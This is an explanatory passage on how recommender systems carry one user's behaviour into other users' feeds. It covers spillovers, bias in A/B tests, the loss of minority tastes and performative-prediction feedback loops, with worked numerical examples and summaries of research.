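A system that gives users more control over their own feeds may also let them interfere more with other people's. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) measure both effects in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*. "Reachability" is how much a user can change her own recommendations, and "stability" is how little those recommendations change when someone else's ratings do. In their experiments, matrix factorisation had higher reachability but lower stability than a recurrent neural network, which reads each user's history in order.

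### One viewer among a few

In the MovieLens audit, the films that failed the test had fewer ratings, and lower ones, than the films that passed. The chef's video shows one way this can happen. Training usually includes a penalty that keeps vectors short, and with little data the penalty dominates. Suppose all of the chef's viewers have the vector (1, 1) and respond very well, with a value of 1.2 each (1 for finishing and 0.2 for a like). If n people have watched and the penalty has strength 10, the best-fitting vector has both numbers equal to

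1.2n/(2n + 10)

This gives 0.4 with ten viewers, as in the example, and approaches 0.6 with thousands. The video leaves the triangle when both numbers exceed 0.5, which happens when the 26th person watches it. The system can then rank it first for people who like both cooking and music, so the 26th viewer changes what others can see in a way the millionth could not.

Simple averages show the same contrast. If five people have rated a video and one changes her rating from one star to five, the average rises by 0.8. With a million ratings, the same change raises the average by 0.000004.

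A vote on an item with few votes moves its score further, but that score affects fewer people. Suppose a video with five votes would reach 50 people, one with a million votes would reach 10 million, and each audience grows or shrinks in proportion to the share of favourable votes. Changing one vote shifts the first video's share by a fifth and the second's by a millionth, which is about ten viewers in either case. A vote on the first video has a much larger effect only if the system then promotes that video much more widely because of its early votes.

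Designers often reduce the weight of a single vote by adding imaginary average votes to each item's total. With ten such votes, one real vote among five counts for a fifteenth of the result instead of a fifth. The penalty in the chef example works similarly. The added votes make items with few real votes harder to manipulate, but they also slow the rise of good new items.

### Users who supply most of the data

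Activity on large services is very uneven. *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, a 2019 Pew Research Center report by Wojcik and Hughes, found that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of all tweets by American adults. Views and likes may be spread more evenly.

If the training data of a service with 100 million users followed this split, though, with equal activity within each group, each heavy user would supply 36 times as much data as each light user. The average over this data would vary by chance about as much as an average over 15.5 million equally active people. The heavy users together would largely determine what the model learned, but each would still have very little influence.

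Even a user who is a thousand times as active as average supplies only 0.001% of the data. If she reversed all her choices, the overall click rate would move by at most 0.00001, about a fifth of the standard error in the earlier example of 100 million clicks. She can matter much more on a narrow topic. If a discussion of a town's politics has 20,000 comments and she wrote 2,000 of them, she supplies a tenth of the comments the model can learn from.

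In *Political communication on social media* (2020), Papakyriakopoulos, Medina Serrano and Hegelich analysed comments and likes on the posts of German political parties and found that hyperactive users became opinion leaders and influenced which topics received attention. They then trained collaborative filtering and deep learning recommenders on simulated political networks. The recommendations depended on whether the data and the method took hyperactivity into account. The researchers could also manipulate the results by placing hyperactive users at chosen points in the network.

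This is evidence against the strictest version of the claim, that no user can direct her effect on the system. But it comes from simulations in which the researchers knew the network and chose the positions, whereas an ordinary user knows neither the network nor her place in it. Companies can also use the weighting and clipping described earlier to limit heavy users' influence.

### "My click changes nothing, so it does not matter"

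Someone might conclude from all this that she need not care how her clicks affect others. Her argument would run:

1. Other people will see the same recommendations whether or not I click.
2. If an act makes no difference to other people, its effects on them give me no reason to do it or avoid it.
3. So the effects on other people give me no reason to click or not to click.

The first premise can fail for rare items, as the 26th viewer shows. For a popular video, it is almost certainly true on any given occasion, but that is not enough to support the conclusion. A small chance of a large effect can be a good reason to act, which is why people insure their houses.

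Shelly Kagan makes this reply in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), using the example of buying a chicken. Suppose a shop orders another 25 chickens each time it has sold 25, so only one purchase in 25 triggers an order. A buyer who doesn't know the current count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of her purchase is one chicken. This equals the average effect, which is the total number of chickens ordered divided by the number of purchases.

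Mark Budolfson objects to this step in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response* (2019). He argues that real supply chains contain waste and spare stock, which absorb small changes in demand. The chance that one purchase affects production, and therefore its expected effect, may then be far smaller than we would estimate from the average.

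A ranking threshold shows what the disagreement turns on. Take the earlier service, which promotes a video to all 100 million users if enough of them click. The click rate averages 50% and, with correlated choices, typically varies by about five percentage points. If it follows a bell curve, the chance that one click decides the outcome depends heavily on where the company puts the threshold:

| Clicks needed for promotion | Chance that one click decides | Expected extra viewers per click | Average effect per click needed |
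|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of users | 1 in 12.5 million | 8 | 2 |
| 60% of users | 1 in 93 million | about 1 | 1.7 |
| 70% of users | 1 in 37 billion | about 0.003 | 1.4 |

The expected number of extra viewers is the chance that one click decides the outcome, multiplied by the 100 million people the promotion would reach. The last column shows the average effect per click, which is 100 million divided by the number of clicks needed. This average overstates a click's expected effect by a factor of about 500 at a threshold of 70%, as Budolfson warns, but understates it at 50%, where a click does more than Kagan's reasoning suggests.

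So the expected effect of a click depends on what the user knows about how close the video is to the threshold. If she has no idea, the average is a fair estimate. If she has good reason to think the video is far from the threshold, her click has almost no expected effect. This is the case for a video with hardly any clicks, which is nowhere near being one of the few hundred candidates for anyone's feed.

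Most ranking systems, however, have many small thresholds, because two items change places at a slightly different score for each user. With enough thresholds, some are nearly always close to being crossed, which brings the expected effect of one click nearer to the average. But to have a reason to click, a user also needs to know the direction of the change. Her click predictably helps the video she clicked on, but Oh and colleagues' deletion experiments suggest that its effects on the rest of the ranking are practically unpredictable. If those effects are equally likely to be good or bad, they give her no reason to click or not to click.

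Even the predictable part matters only to the extent that the video is better or worse than the one it replaces. If a click is expected to lead eight more people to watch, that is a weak reason to click on a slightly better recipe, but a stronger reason not to click on a video that teaches a dangerous way of preserving food.

Some philosophers reject the second premise as well. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. On this view, a user who helps to make a cruel video popular can be at fault even if it would have spread just as far without her, and even if her click had no chance of changing the ranking. The view does require some account of which clicks belong to the same set.

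## How users change one another's recommendations through the shared model

The training algorithm pools users' clicks. When one group of people changes what it watches, the item vectors change, and so do the recommendations for people with similar tastes, even if the two groups never meet. This is a spillover, an effect of one user's behaviour or treatment on what other users see or do.

### From one group's viewing to another group's feed

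In the two-number model from earlier, with one number for cooking and one for music, a newly uploaded video about pickling cabbage starts with the vector (0, 0), so its predicted score is 0 for everyone. Cooking fans in Poland, whose vectors are all (1, 0), find it by searching and watch it to the end. With the same training penalty as in the singing chef example, the video's cooking number is n/(n + 10) after n such viewers, or 0.9 after 90. Its music number stays at 0 because viewers whose own music number is 0 cannot affect it.

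A woman in Portugal and a music fan have done nothing new, and neither knows anyone in Poland. The woman's vector is (0.9, 0.1), so her predicted score for the video is now 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the video may well appear at the top of her page when she opens the app. The music fan's vector is (0, 1), which still gives a predicted score of 0.

Other people's behaviour can also change what the system infers about a user whose own history stays the same. Suppose a new user has finished only the guitar lesson, whose vector is (0, 1). The shortest user vector that predicts this is (0, 1), which gives her a score of 0 for the bread video. If many cooking fans then take up the guitar, the lesson's vector might move to (0.5, 1). The shortest user vector that predicts her history becomes (0.4, 0.8), and her score for the bread video rises to 0.4.

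Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad (2023), in *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative*, write this dependence as a single sum. They study principal component analysis (PCA), a close relative of matrix factorisation that summarises a table by its few strongest patterns. The predicted score of user i for item j is

X̂(i,j) = Σ over items j′ of P(j,j′) · X(i,j′)

The X(i,j′) are user i's own responses, so she controls her row of X. P(j,j′) measures how similar items j and j′ are, based on the behaviour of all users.

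### A network of people who have never met

Brennan and colleagues describe these spillovers as a network, in which two users have a strong link if the system learns a lot about one from the other. They use it to model an A/B test of two versions of a recommender:

Y_i = β(z_i) + δ(z_i) · M + Σ over users j of w_ij · γ(z_i, z_j)

- Y_i is the outcome for user i, such as the minutes she watches per day.
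- z_i is the version she gets: 0 for the old one (control) and 1 for the new one (treatment).
- β(z_i) is the direct effect of her own version.
- M is the number of items in the catalogue, and δ(z_i) is what her version gains from each additional item.
- w_ij is the strength of the link from user j to user i.
- γ(z_i, z_j) is the value, to someone on version z_i, of data from someone on version z_j.

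Nobody can observe the weights w_ij directly, but a company can estimate them from the items two users have in common. In the earlier table of four users, Ana has two finished videos in common with Ben, one with Dev and none with Chloe. Her links to them would then have weights in the proportions 2, 1 and 0.

On a large service, each link has a tiny weight, but a group's links can add up to a large weight. If people who account for a quarter of the total weight of Ana's links switch to the new version, her outcome changes a quarter as much as it would if everyone she is linked to switched.

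### The country experiment

Brennan and colleagues looked for such spillovers in an experiment on a commercial recommender with millions of users. The company boosted recently published content in a randomly chosen 25% of countries and left the algorithm unchanged in the rest. The researchers expected viewers in the boosted countries to watch more new content, and so reveal which new items people like. They expected the shared model to then recommend the successful items to similar viewers in the other countries.

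For each country, the researchers calculated exposure to the boosted countries, meaning how much its users engage with the same content as users in those countries. They then compared how much recent content each country consumed before and during the experiment. Among control countries, the increase grew roughly linearly with exposure, as the equation predicts. Among boosted countries, exposure made almost no difference. In the equation's terms, data from the new and old versions had different effects on control users, but not on treated users.

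The result is good evidence that the shared model carries one population's behaviour to another, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is. The published figures are scaled so that the average boosted country equals 1, so readers can't tell how many extra views there were. The analysis compares each country with its own past, and Brennan and colleagues say it does not rigorously establish how much grouping users by country reduces errors in a test. They also note that countries are imperfect groups, because people in different countries watch some of the same things, and that their equation ignores differences between users on the same version.

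Another problem is that the company randomised the boost but not the similarity between countries. Control countries with high exposure may, for instance, share a language with the boosted ones, so residents of the two groups may have influenced one another by sending links rather than through the shared model. And since whole countries changed their viewing at once, the experiment is not evidence that any single viewer had a noticeable effect abroad.

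### How pooled data can mislead an A/B test

Comparing the two groups of countries directly would understate the effect of the boost, because users in some control countries also consumed more recent content. Brennan and colleagues call this kind of error symbiosis bias. It arises when both versions in an A/B test train on pooled data, so each version's results depend partly on data the other produced.

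The bias can even reverse the result of a test. Suppose the old version of a recommender shows only videos that users are likely to watch, while the new version also tries unfamiliar ones. These trials reduce viewing by one minute per day for each user of the new version, but they produce better training data. Data from the old version alone adds one minute per day for every user, and data from the new version alone adds three. In a test with half the users on each version, the pooled data adds two minutes for everyone. The test therefore shows users of the new version watching one minute less than users of the old one, even though switching everyone from the old version to the new one would increase viewing by one minute per user.

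| Minutes per day | Everyone on old | Old half of test | New half of test | Everyone on new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Effect of the data | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A full launch of the new version would raise viewing by a minute because everyone would benefit from the better data, even though the new version appears to lose by a minute in the test.

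If W is the average total weight of a user's links to other people, the general formula for the error in such a test is

error = ½W · [γ(0,0) + γ(1,0) − γ(0,1) − γ(1,1)]

Here W is 1, data from the old version is worth 1 to everybody, and data from the new version is worth 3. The error is therefore ½ × (1 + 1 − 3 − 3) = −2, which is the test's −1 minus the true +1.

This can happen even when both versions use the same prediction models. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) gives the example of a video platform that ranks by a weighted sum of two predictions: the chance that a viewer finishes a video and the time she spends on it. A company tests a higher weight on time. The treatment group gets more long videos, so the pooled data contains more of them. This shifts both predictions, which changes the recommendations in both groups.

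Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the gaming platform Roblox, report signs of such errors in practice in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*. A new thumbnail format showed no significant benefit in two separate phases of testing before launch, but a consistent benefit afterwards. Changes to ranking objectives also did better after launch than in tests. They give no figures, and the training data is only one possible reason. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails once the new format was widespread, and the test group may have been too small for multiplayer games to work well. All three would put the new version at a disadvantage while most users are still on the old one.

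### Ways to keep the two versions apart

Brennan and colleagues compare three test designs that reduce the bias, and Si proposes changing the training instead. The table shows all four methods applied to the example, where the true effect is +1 minute.

| Method | What the company does | Result in the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | Trains both versions on all data | −1 | Each version benefits from the other's data |
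| Separate data | Trains each version only on its own users' data | 0 | Each version has less data |
| Clustered users | Assigns whole groups of similar users to one version | +0.6 | Fewer units to compare |
| Divided catalogue | Separates the data and also gives each version half the items | 0 | Less data and fewer items |
| Weighted training | Reweights the pooled data for each version | Not covered by the equation | Needs accurate estimates of where data came from |

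Separate data yields 0 in the example because each version learns from only half the users. The old version's data is then worth half a minute instead of one, and the new version's is worth 1.5 minutes instead of three. After subtracting the new version's direct loss of one minute, the two versions tie. The calculation assumes that half the data is worth half as much, but real systems may lose less. The loss from having less data is also unequal if one version has far fewer users than the other. One solution is to compare two groups of equal size and leave everyone else out of the analysis.

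The figure for clustered users assumes that 80% of the weight of each user's links lies within her own group, so a fifth of the original error remains. Clustering leaves both versions with as much data as before, but it makes the result less precise because the company compares perhaps a hundred countries instead of a hundred million people.

A divided catalogue gives the same result as separate data here only because both versions are assumed to gain equally from a larger catalogue. If one version depends more on having many items, halving the catalogue adds another error.

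How these designs rank depends on the circumstances. In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, Brennan and colleagues tested pairs of algorithms, including random recommendations and two kinds of collaborative filtering. In the worst cases, pooled data made an algorithm look almost ten times as successful as it would have been on its own. All three designs reduced this error. Dividing the catalogue reduced it most, and clustering reduced it least. But the other two designs can make an algorithm look less successful than it would be on its own, because they take away data or items, and clustering did not.

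Weighted training uses all the data but weights each record according to how likely it is to have come from the version being trained. Suppose half the users are on each version, and long videos make up 60% of what the new version shows and 40% of what the old one shows. Long videos then make up 50% of the pooled data. A long video has a 60% chance of coming from the new version, so the system gives it a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 when training that version. A short video gets 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The weighted share of long videos is 0.5 × 1.2 = 60%, the same as if the new version had produced all the data. Si proves that accurate weights recover the right mix in general, and tests the method in simulations. Brennan and colleagues warn that the probabilities may be hard to estimate on a real service.

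Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, propose a compromise between full sharing and full separation of data for advertising, where a model chooses an advertisement and bids for the space to show it. When training one model, they use another model's records only where the two models would have made sufficiently similar choices. In a simulation, they measured how far each training method moved a model's choices from those of a reference model that had never shared data. The distance was 6.61 with full sharing, 0.80 with full separation and 0.51 with a filter that kept 22% of the other model's records.

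They also ran a live test for one advertiser, whose final stage lasted three days. The cost per click, in local currency, was 19.58 with the reference model, 20.02 with a model trained with a filter on bids, 9.73 under full sharing and 10.74 under full separation. The test measured how close each result was to the reference, not which was cheapest. The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the warning that separating the data can cause almost as large an error as sharing it.

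### When the better version still wins

Companies often need to know only which version is better, not by how much. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, work out when a test on pooled data correctly identifies the better version. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it does not know. It can explore, trying options to learn about them, or exploit, choosing the option that looks best so far. Its regret is the total payoff it loses compared with always choosing the best option.

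In one example, a platform recommends cleaning companies and learns from customers' ratings. A greedy algorithm always recommends the company with the highest average rating so far. If the best company gets a bad first rating, the algorithm may never recommend it again. Its expected regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of customers, T. With a good algorithm that keeps exploring a little, regret grows only like log T.

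In an A/B test with shared ratings, the exploring algorithm keeps trying out companies, and the greedy one uses the results without experimenting itself. Li, Wang and Wang prove that the greedy algorithm's expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive, while the exploring algorithm's regret keeps growing because of its experiments. On average, the greedy algorithm wins the test, even though it would perform far worse on its own.

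If one algorithm is worse because it explores too much, the test correctly identifies the other as better. The excessive exploration hurts that algorithm's own users whether or not the two algorithms share data. Pooled data therefore tends to mislead companies about versions that explore too little.

The researchers also suggest a check that companies can run while gradually rolling out a new version to more users. If the average result across all users worsens as more of them move to the apparent winner, the test has probably picked the wrong version. In the earlier example, the old version appears to win by a minute, but average viewing falls from 1.5 minutes with half the users on it to 1.25 with three quarters and 1 with everyone. The proofs assume that one option is best for everyone and that payoffs do not change over time, whereas recommenders serve people with different and changing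 tastes.

### Tastes the shared model leaves out

The shared model helps people most when many others have similar tastes. A user with unusual tastes has few strong links, and a model with limited capacity may leave her tastes out altogether. Suppose four cooking fans and two music fans have finished every video on their own subject and skipped all the rest:

| | Bread | Knives | Soup | Guitar | Concert |
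|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four cooking fans | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of two music fans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A model with two numbers per user and two per video can reproduce this table exactly. With only one number each, every prediction is the product of one user number and one video number. This is a low-rank approximation, where the rank is how many numbers the model has for each user and video. The model can no longer represent both groups: if everyone's number is 1 and every video's number is 1, it predicts that cooking fans will watch concerts. Its options include:

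| Model | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 for cooking fans and cooking videos, 0 for the rest | 4 |
| 1 for music fans and music videos, 0 for the rest | 12 |
| 1 for everyone and every video | 14 |

The first of these has the smallest possible squared error, even if fractions are allowed. It gives the music fans a predicted score of 0 for every video, so the system has no basis for recommending them a concert video over a soup video. Their tastes are consistent and fully recorded, but they account for only 4 finished videos, compared with 12 for the cooking fans.

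One more music fan would raise that to 6 and change nothing. With seven music fans and 14 finished videos, the best one-number model would represent music and drop cooking, even though the seventh fan behaves just like the other six. In a larger table made of separate blocks like these, a model with r numbers keeps the r blocks with the most finished videos.

Missing data can have a similar effect. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) defines a majority-minority matrix as one that can be rearranged into two such blocks, and proves that a system may never learn the minority's preferences if certain key ratings are missing. The system can't infer those ratings from the majority's, because the two groups' preferences have nothing in common. It can counter this by deliberately showing minority items, or users can promote those items.

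Large recommenders use far more than one number per item, so they are less likely to lose a taste completely. But Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad found the same tendency in data on 1,867 users and 1,529 artists from the music service LastFM. They added patterns to a PCA model one at a time, starting with the strongest. The model needed 78 patterns on average to halve its error for the most popular tenth of artists, and 455 for the least popular tenth. It needed more than 1,000 patterns to bring its error for the singer Claudia Leitte below 20% of the initial value.

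Another problem was that some of the strongest patterns each described a single very popular artist. The model could reproduce how much people already listened to that artist, but it learned little about who else might like them. The researchers corrected for both problems by giving less popular artists more weight in training, which also improved the recommendations.

### Why noise hurts minorities more

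Even a system with enough capacity for every taste has to infer each user's taste from her behaviour, which is an unreliable guide. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models a system designed to recommend what each user likes, but which observes her preferences with error. A minority share α of users likes one kind of content, and everyone else likes another. The system combines its noisy observation of the user with how common each taste is, then recommends the kind she is more likely to prefer.

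In one version, the observation is a number that averages 0 for minority users and 1 for majority users, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation κ. The system recommends minority content if the number is below

x* = ½ + κ² · ln(α/(1 − α))

With equal groups, the logarithm is 0 and the boundary lies halfway, at ½. If α is 10%, the logarithm is about −2.2, so the boundary moves further towards and past the minority's average as the noise increases. The formula gives these results:

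| Noise κ | Minority users served correctly | Majority users served correctly | Share of recommendations that are minority content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 93% | 99.5% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 98.2% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 99.7% | 0.8% |

The system measures both groups' preferences equally badly, but almost all the harm falls on minority users. When its evidence about a user is weak, it relies more on what other users like, which is usually right for majority users and wrong for minority users.

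Haupt proves that when the noise is symmetric between the groups, minority content makes up no more than the minority's share of the population. Without symmetry, it can make up anything from zero to twice that share. Suppose minority users are 10% of the population, and the system recognises eight ninths of majority users with certainty but can't tell the rest from minority users. The ambiguous group is then half minority and half majority. If the system gives all of them minority content, it serves every minority user correctly but only 89% of majority users.

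In the theory, whether noise harms minorities depends on which group's preferences are easier to measure. Haupt considers a large asymmetry between the groups unlikely in many settings, and minority users' preferences may often be harder to measure because fewer people supply data on the items they like.

### When tastes change as well

So far, other people's behaviour has changed what a user sees, while her tastes have stayed the same. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2025), Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath let recommendations change tastes too. Each user n has a taste vector ψ_n, and each item k has a vector w_k. At every step, one user arrives, with user n arriving with probability λ_n. The system recommends an item, observes a noisy rating that depends on how well the item matches her taste, and updates one set of parameters that it uses for everybody. The user's taste then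 moves towards the item she was given:

new ψ_n = old ψ_n + β · (w_k − old ψ_n)

Here β is the size of the step, not the direct effect in the earlier equation. Users who did not arrive keep the same tastes. The system treats tastes as fixed when it fits its parameters to the whole history of ratings.

The system also has a fixed description of each user, and it tends to give similar recommendations to people with similar descriptions. In one numerical example, users 1 and 3 have almost identical descriptions, (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.01), while user 2 has (0, 1). Lankireddy and colleagues changed only how often each user arrived:

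| Share of visits by users 1, 2 and 3 | What happens to users 1 and 3 |
|---|---|
| 49%, 49%, 2% | They receive similar recommendations, and user 3 ends up with user 1's tastes |
| 49%, 2%, 49% | The system learns to tell them apart, and their tastes diverge |

In the first case, user 3 rarely uses the system, so it has too little data to distinguish her from user 1, who uses it often. It gives her recommendations that suit user 1, and her tastes gradually move towards them. User 1 has in effect changed user 3's tastes, although the two have never interacted.

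Users' descriptions also affect whose tastes they end up sharing. In another example, where three users' visits were split 30%, 30% and 40%, user 3 ended up with the same tastes as whichever of the other two had a description closer to hers. In a simulation of 100 users with random descriptions, about 70 came to prefer the same item, which is an early sign of the homogenisation that feedback loops can produce in the long run.

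These results rest on strong assumptions, and the researchers did not test them on real people. In the model, a recommendation always pulls a user's taste towards the item, even if she dislikes it, and nothing else changes her taste, including friends, news and boredom. The items and the descriptions never change, and each user keeps visiting at the same average rate.

The example with three users also exaggerates what one person could do on a large service, where nobody accounts for 49% of visits. It fits better if each "user" stands for a group. People who visit only on Sundays may receive recommendations that suit the daily visitors they resemble, and if the model correctly describes how tastes change, the Sunday visitors may come to like those recommendations.

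## Why the feedback loop follows what users have in common

When recommendations change what people watch, the company trains its next model on behaviour that the present model helped to produce. Researchers call this performative prediction, because making the prediction changes the outcome. If a system predicts that a video will do well, it shows the video to more people, who then watch it. A prediction can also cause the opposite outcome, as when a navigation app predicts light traffic on a road and so many drivers take it that it jams.

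Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate the forecast. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that at least one forecast will still come true after publication, provided the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

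### Retraining until nothing changes

Let θ stand for all the parameters of a model, as before, and D(θ) for the distribution of the data that the service collects while it uses that model. In ordinary machine learning, the data have the same distribution whatever the model. Here D depends on θ, and repeated retraining means taking this step again and again:

next θ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(present θ)

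A model is performatively stable if the step returns the same model, because no other model would fit the data it produces any better.

Suppose people would watch a video for 6 minutes if the system didn't promote it, and each minute the system predicts adds 0.4 minutes because the video gets a better place on the page. If the system first predicts 0 minutes, people watch for 6. It then predicts 6 and they watch for 8.4, then it predicts 8.4 and they watch for 9.36, and the predictions approach 10. At 10 the prediction matches the outcome, since 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10. If each predicted minute added 1.2 minutes instead, the predictions would grow without limit.

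The general theorem, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner take from earlier work by Perdomo and colleagues, says that retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning the most that the distribution can shift when the parameters change by one unit.
- γ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from the best ones.
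- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point changes by one unit.

Retraining settles at a stable point if the model's influence on the data is weak compared with how firmly the data determine the model. Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. In the video example, with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.4, so the distance shrinks from 10 to 4, then 1.6, then 0.64.

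A stable point isn't necessarily good for anyone. The data that a stable model collects give the company no reason to change it, but a different model would produce different data and might do better on them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds that retraining can settle on a model that is far from the best available, or on one that depends on where the retraining started.

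The model with the lowest loss is not necessarily good for users, because the loss measures only prediction errors. A company can reduce those errors by learning what people do, or by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

### A loop with two items

Suppose a service has only two videos, A and B, and x is A's share of all views. The system recommends A in the proportion x²/(x² + (1 − x)²), which exaggerates any lead: a video with 60% of the views gets 69% of the recommendations. A fraction a of views follows the recommendations. The rest come from people choosing for themselves, who split evenly between the videos. A's share in the next round is then

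x′ = (1 − a)/2 + a·x²/(x² + (1 − x)²)

If the shares are equal, they stay equal. To see what happens to a small lead, write A's share as ½ + d, which turns the formula into

d′ = 2a·d/(1 + 4d²)

While the lead d is small, the denominator is close to 1, so each round multiplies the lead by about 2a. If a is below ½, the lead shrinks and the videos return to equal shares. If a is above ½, the lead grows until 1 + 4d² equals 2a. The table shows what happens when A starts with 55% of the views.

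| Views that follow recommendations | A's share after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 51.6% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 60% | 61.2% | 68.6% | 72.4% |
| 80% | 82.9% | 88.7% | 88.7% |

This threshold is the theorem's condition in a simple case. If the system predicts A's share with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is 2a, so the condition ε < γ/β becomes a < ½. Above the threshold, B would have won if it had started ahead, so a chance early lead can decide the winner.

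People differ in how often they follow recommendations, but the formula uses only the average. If everyone watches one video per round, a population in which half the users follow recommendations 20% of the time and half 60% of the time behaves exactly like one in which everyone follows them 40% of the time. If the average is 60% and one of 100 million users switches from never following recommendations to always following them, A's long-run share rises by about 0.000000011, or roughly one view per round. If 20 million people who always followed recommendations stopped doing so, the average would fall to 40% and A's lead would disappear.

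The loop can also settle at a point that serves users badly. Suppose half the users prefer B, and 80% of views follow recommendations. A settles at 88.7% of views, so at least 38.7% of all views come from people watching A who would rather watch B. Yet the system's expected squared error, x(1 − x), is lower than it was at equal shares, having fallen from 0.25 to 0.10, because most views now go to A.

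A real recommender would try to show each video to the people who prefer it, so the two-item loop best describes a group of users the system cannot tell apart. The value of a on a real service is also hard to determine. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) attributes 80% of nearly 97 billion hours of Netflix viewing to recommendations. But a member who picks her favourite from a row of recommended films is still partly choosing for herself, so that figure overstates a.

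The threshold also appears beyond the two-video case. In simulations of changing tastes, Lankireddy and colleagues raised one parameter of their model from 7 to 8 and kept everything else the same. At 7, users' tastes ended up at the same point wherever they began, but at 8 the end point depended on the starting point.

### What survives strong feedback

Large recommenders may well break the theorem's condition that a model's influence is weak and smooth. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call this assumption "patently false in practice". One reason is that people often act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold, as when a doctor treats every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level. A tiny change in the model can then cause a jump in the data, and a stable model may not exist. Even without jumps, finding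 a stable model can be computationally intractable when the influence is strong.

Farina and Perdomo get around this by letting the company pick a model at random from a mixture for each prediction. They prove that some mixture is always stable, meaning that no single model would have had a lower loss on the data the mixture produced. Their method finds a stable mixture after a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of parameters. As the required accuracy increases, this becomes exponentially fewer than earlier methods needed, but it is still far too many for a recommender with millions of parameters. The proof also assumes that the loss is convex, or shaped like a bowl with no separate dips, which is not true of neural networks.

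A viewer's habits depend on what earlier models showed her as well as on what the current one shows. The basic theory also leaves this out, because it assumes that a given model always produces the same data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend on the whole history of models. If a learning algorithm's average regret falls towards zero, the sequence of models it produces is stable in a similar sense, meaning that no fixed model would have done better on the data the sequence generated.

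None of these results says which patterns in users' behaviour the loop will preserve. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that it preserves whatever does not depend on the model, even if the model's own influence is much larger. In the earlier example, this stable signal was the 6 minutes that people would watch anyway. Call it s, and let b be the number of minutes that each predicted minute adds. If training includes a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, then

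next prediction = (s + b · present prediction)/(1 + δ)

For positive b, the predictions settle whenever b is less than 1 + δ. If δ is 0.5, they settle even at b = 1.2, which made them explode before. The prediction for a video with s = 6 settles at 6/(1.5 − 1.2) = 20 minutes, and the prediction for one with s = 3 settles at 10. Both are too low, since people watch the first video for 30 minutes and the second for 15. But the predictions still put the videos in the right order, which is what a ranking needs.

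In Hardt's example, a click is 90% the effect of display ranking and 10% the effect of item quality. Repeated retraining would eventually rank items by quality, but it might take a while because each round removes only about a tenth of the error. Reducing the error to a tenth of its original size takes about 22 rounds.

The argument depends on how the feedback works. Suppose promotion helps some videos more than others, with b = 0.6 for the video with s = 6 and b = 1.2 for the one with s = 3. The predictions settle at 6.7 and 10, so the weaker video ranks first. Hardt covers such differences and notes that the stable point then need not follow the original signal. Hardt's analysis also requires each new prediction to be a linear function of the old ones, so it doesn't cover the two-item loop, where the system exaggerates leads. In that loop, suppose 80% of views follow recommendations and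 60% of people choosing for themselves pick A. If A starts with 40% of views, it ends up with about 14%.

The stable signal in a large service's pooled data is mostly what many users would do whatever the system showed them. One person's whims may be just as independent of the model, but averaging over many users largely cancels them and leaves the leanings users share, as the variance formula showed. So if Hardt is right, retraining preserves what users have in common, whether that is a shared judgement of quality or a shared weakness for cliffhangers.

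### Simulated communities

Researchers have mostly studied the loop's long-run effects by simulation. In an early example, *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems* (Zeng, Yeung and colleagues, 2015) found that long-term use of recommendations can create extremely popular items and narrow users' choices. Giving up some short-term accuracy reduced the effect.

The best-known early study is Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. It simulates communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving in each round. Each user has fixed tastes and picks one item per round, based on those tastes and on how high the system ranks each item. The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an "ideal" one that is given exactly how much each user would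 enjoy each item.

They measured homogenisation, the growing similarity between what different users consume, with the Jaccard index. This is the number of items two users have both consumed, divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. If two people have each watched ten videos and five are the same, the index is 5/15, or one third. Some similarity is desirable, since people with similar tastes should enjoy similar things, so the researchers counted only the similarity beyond what the ideal system would produce.

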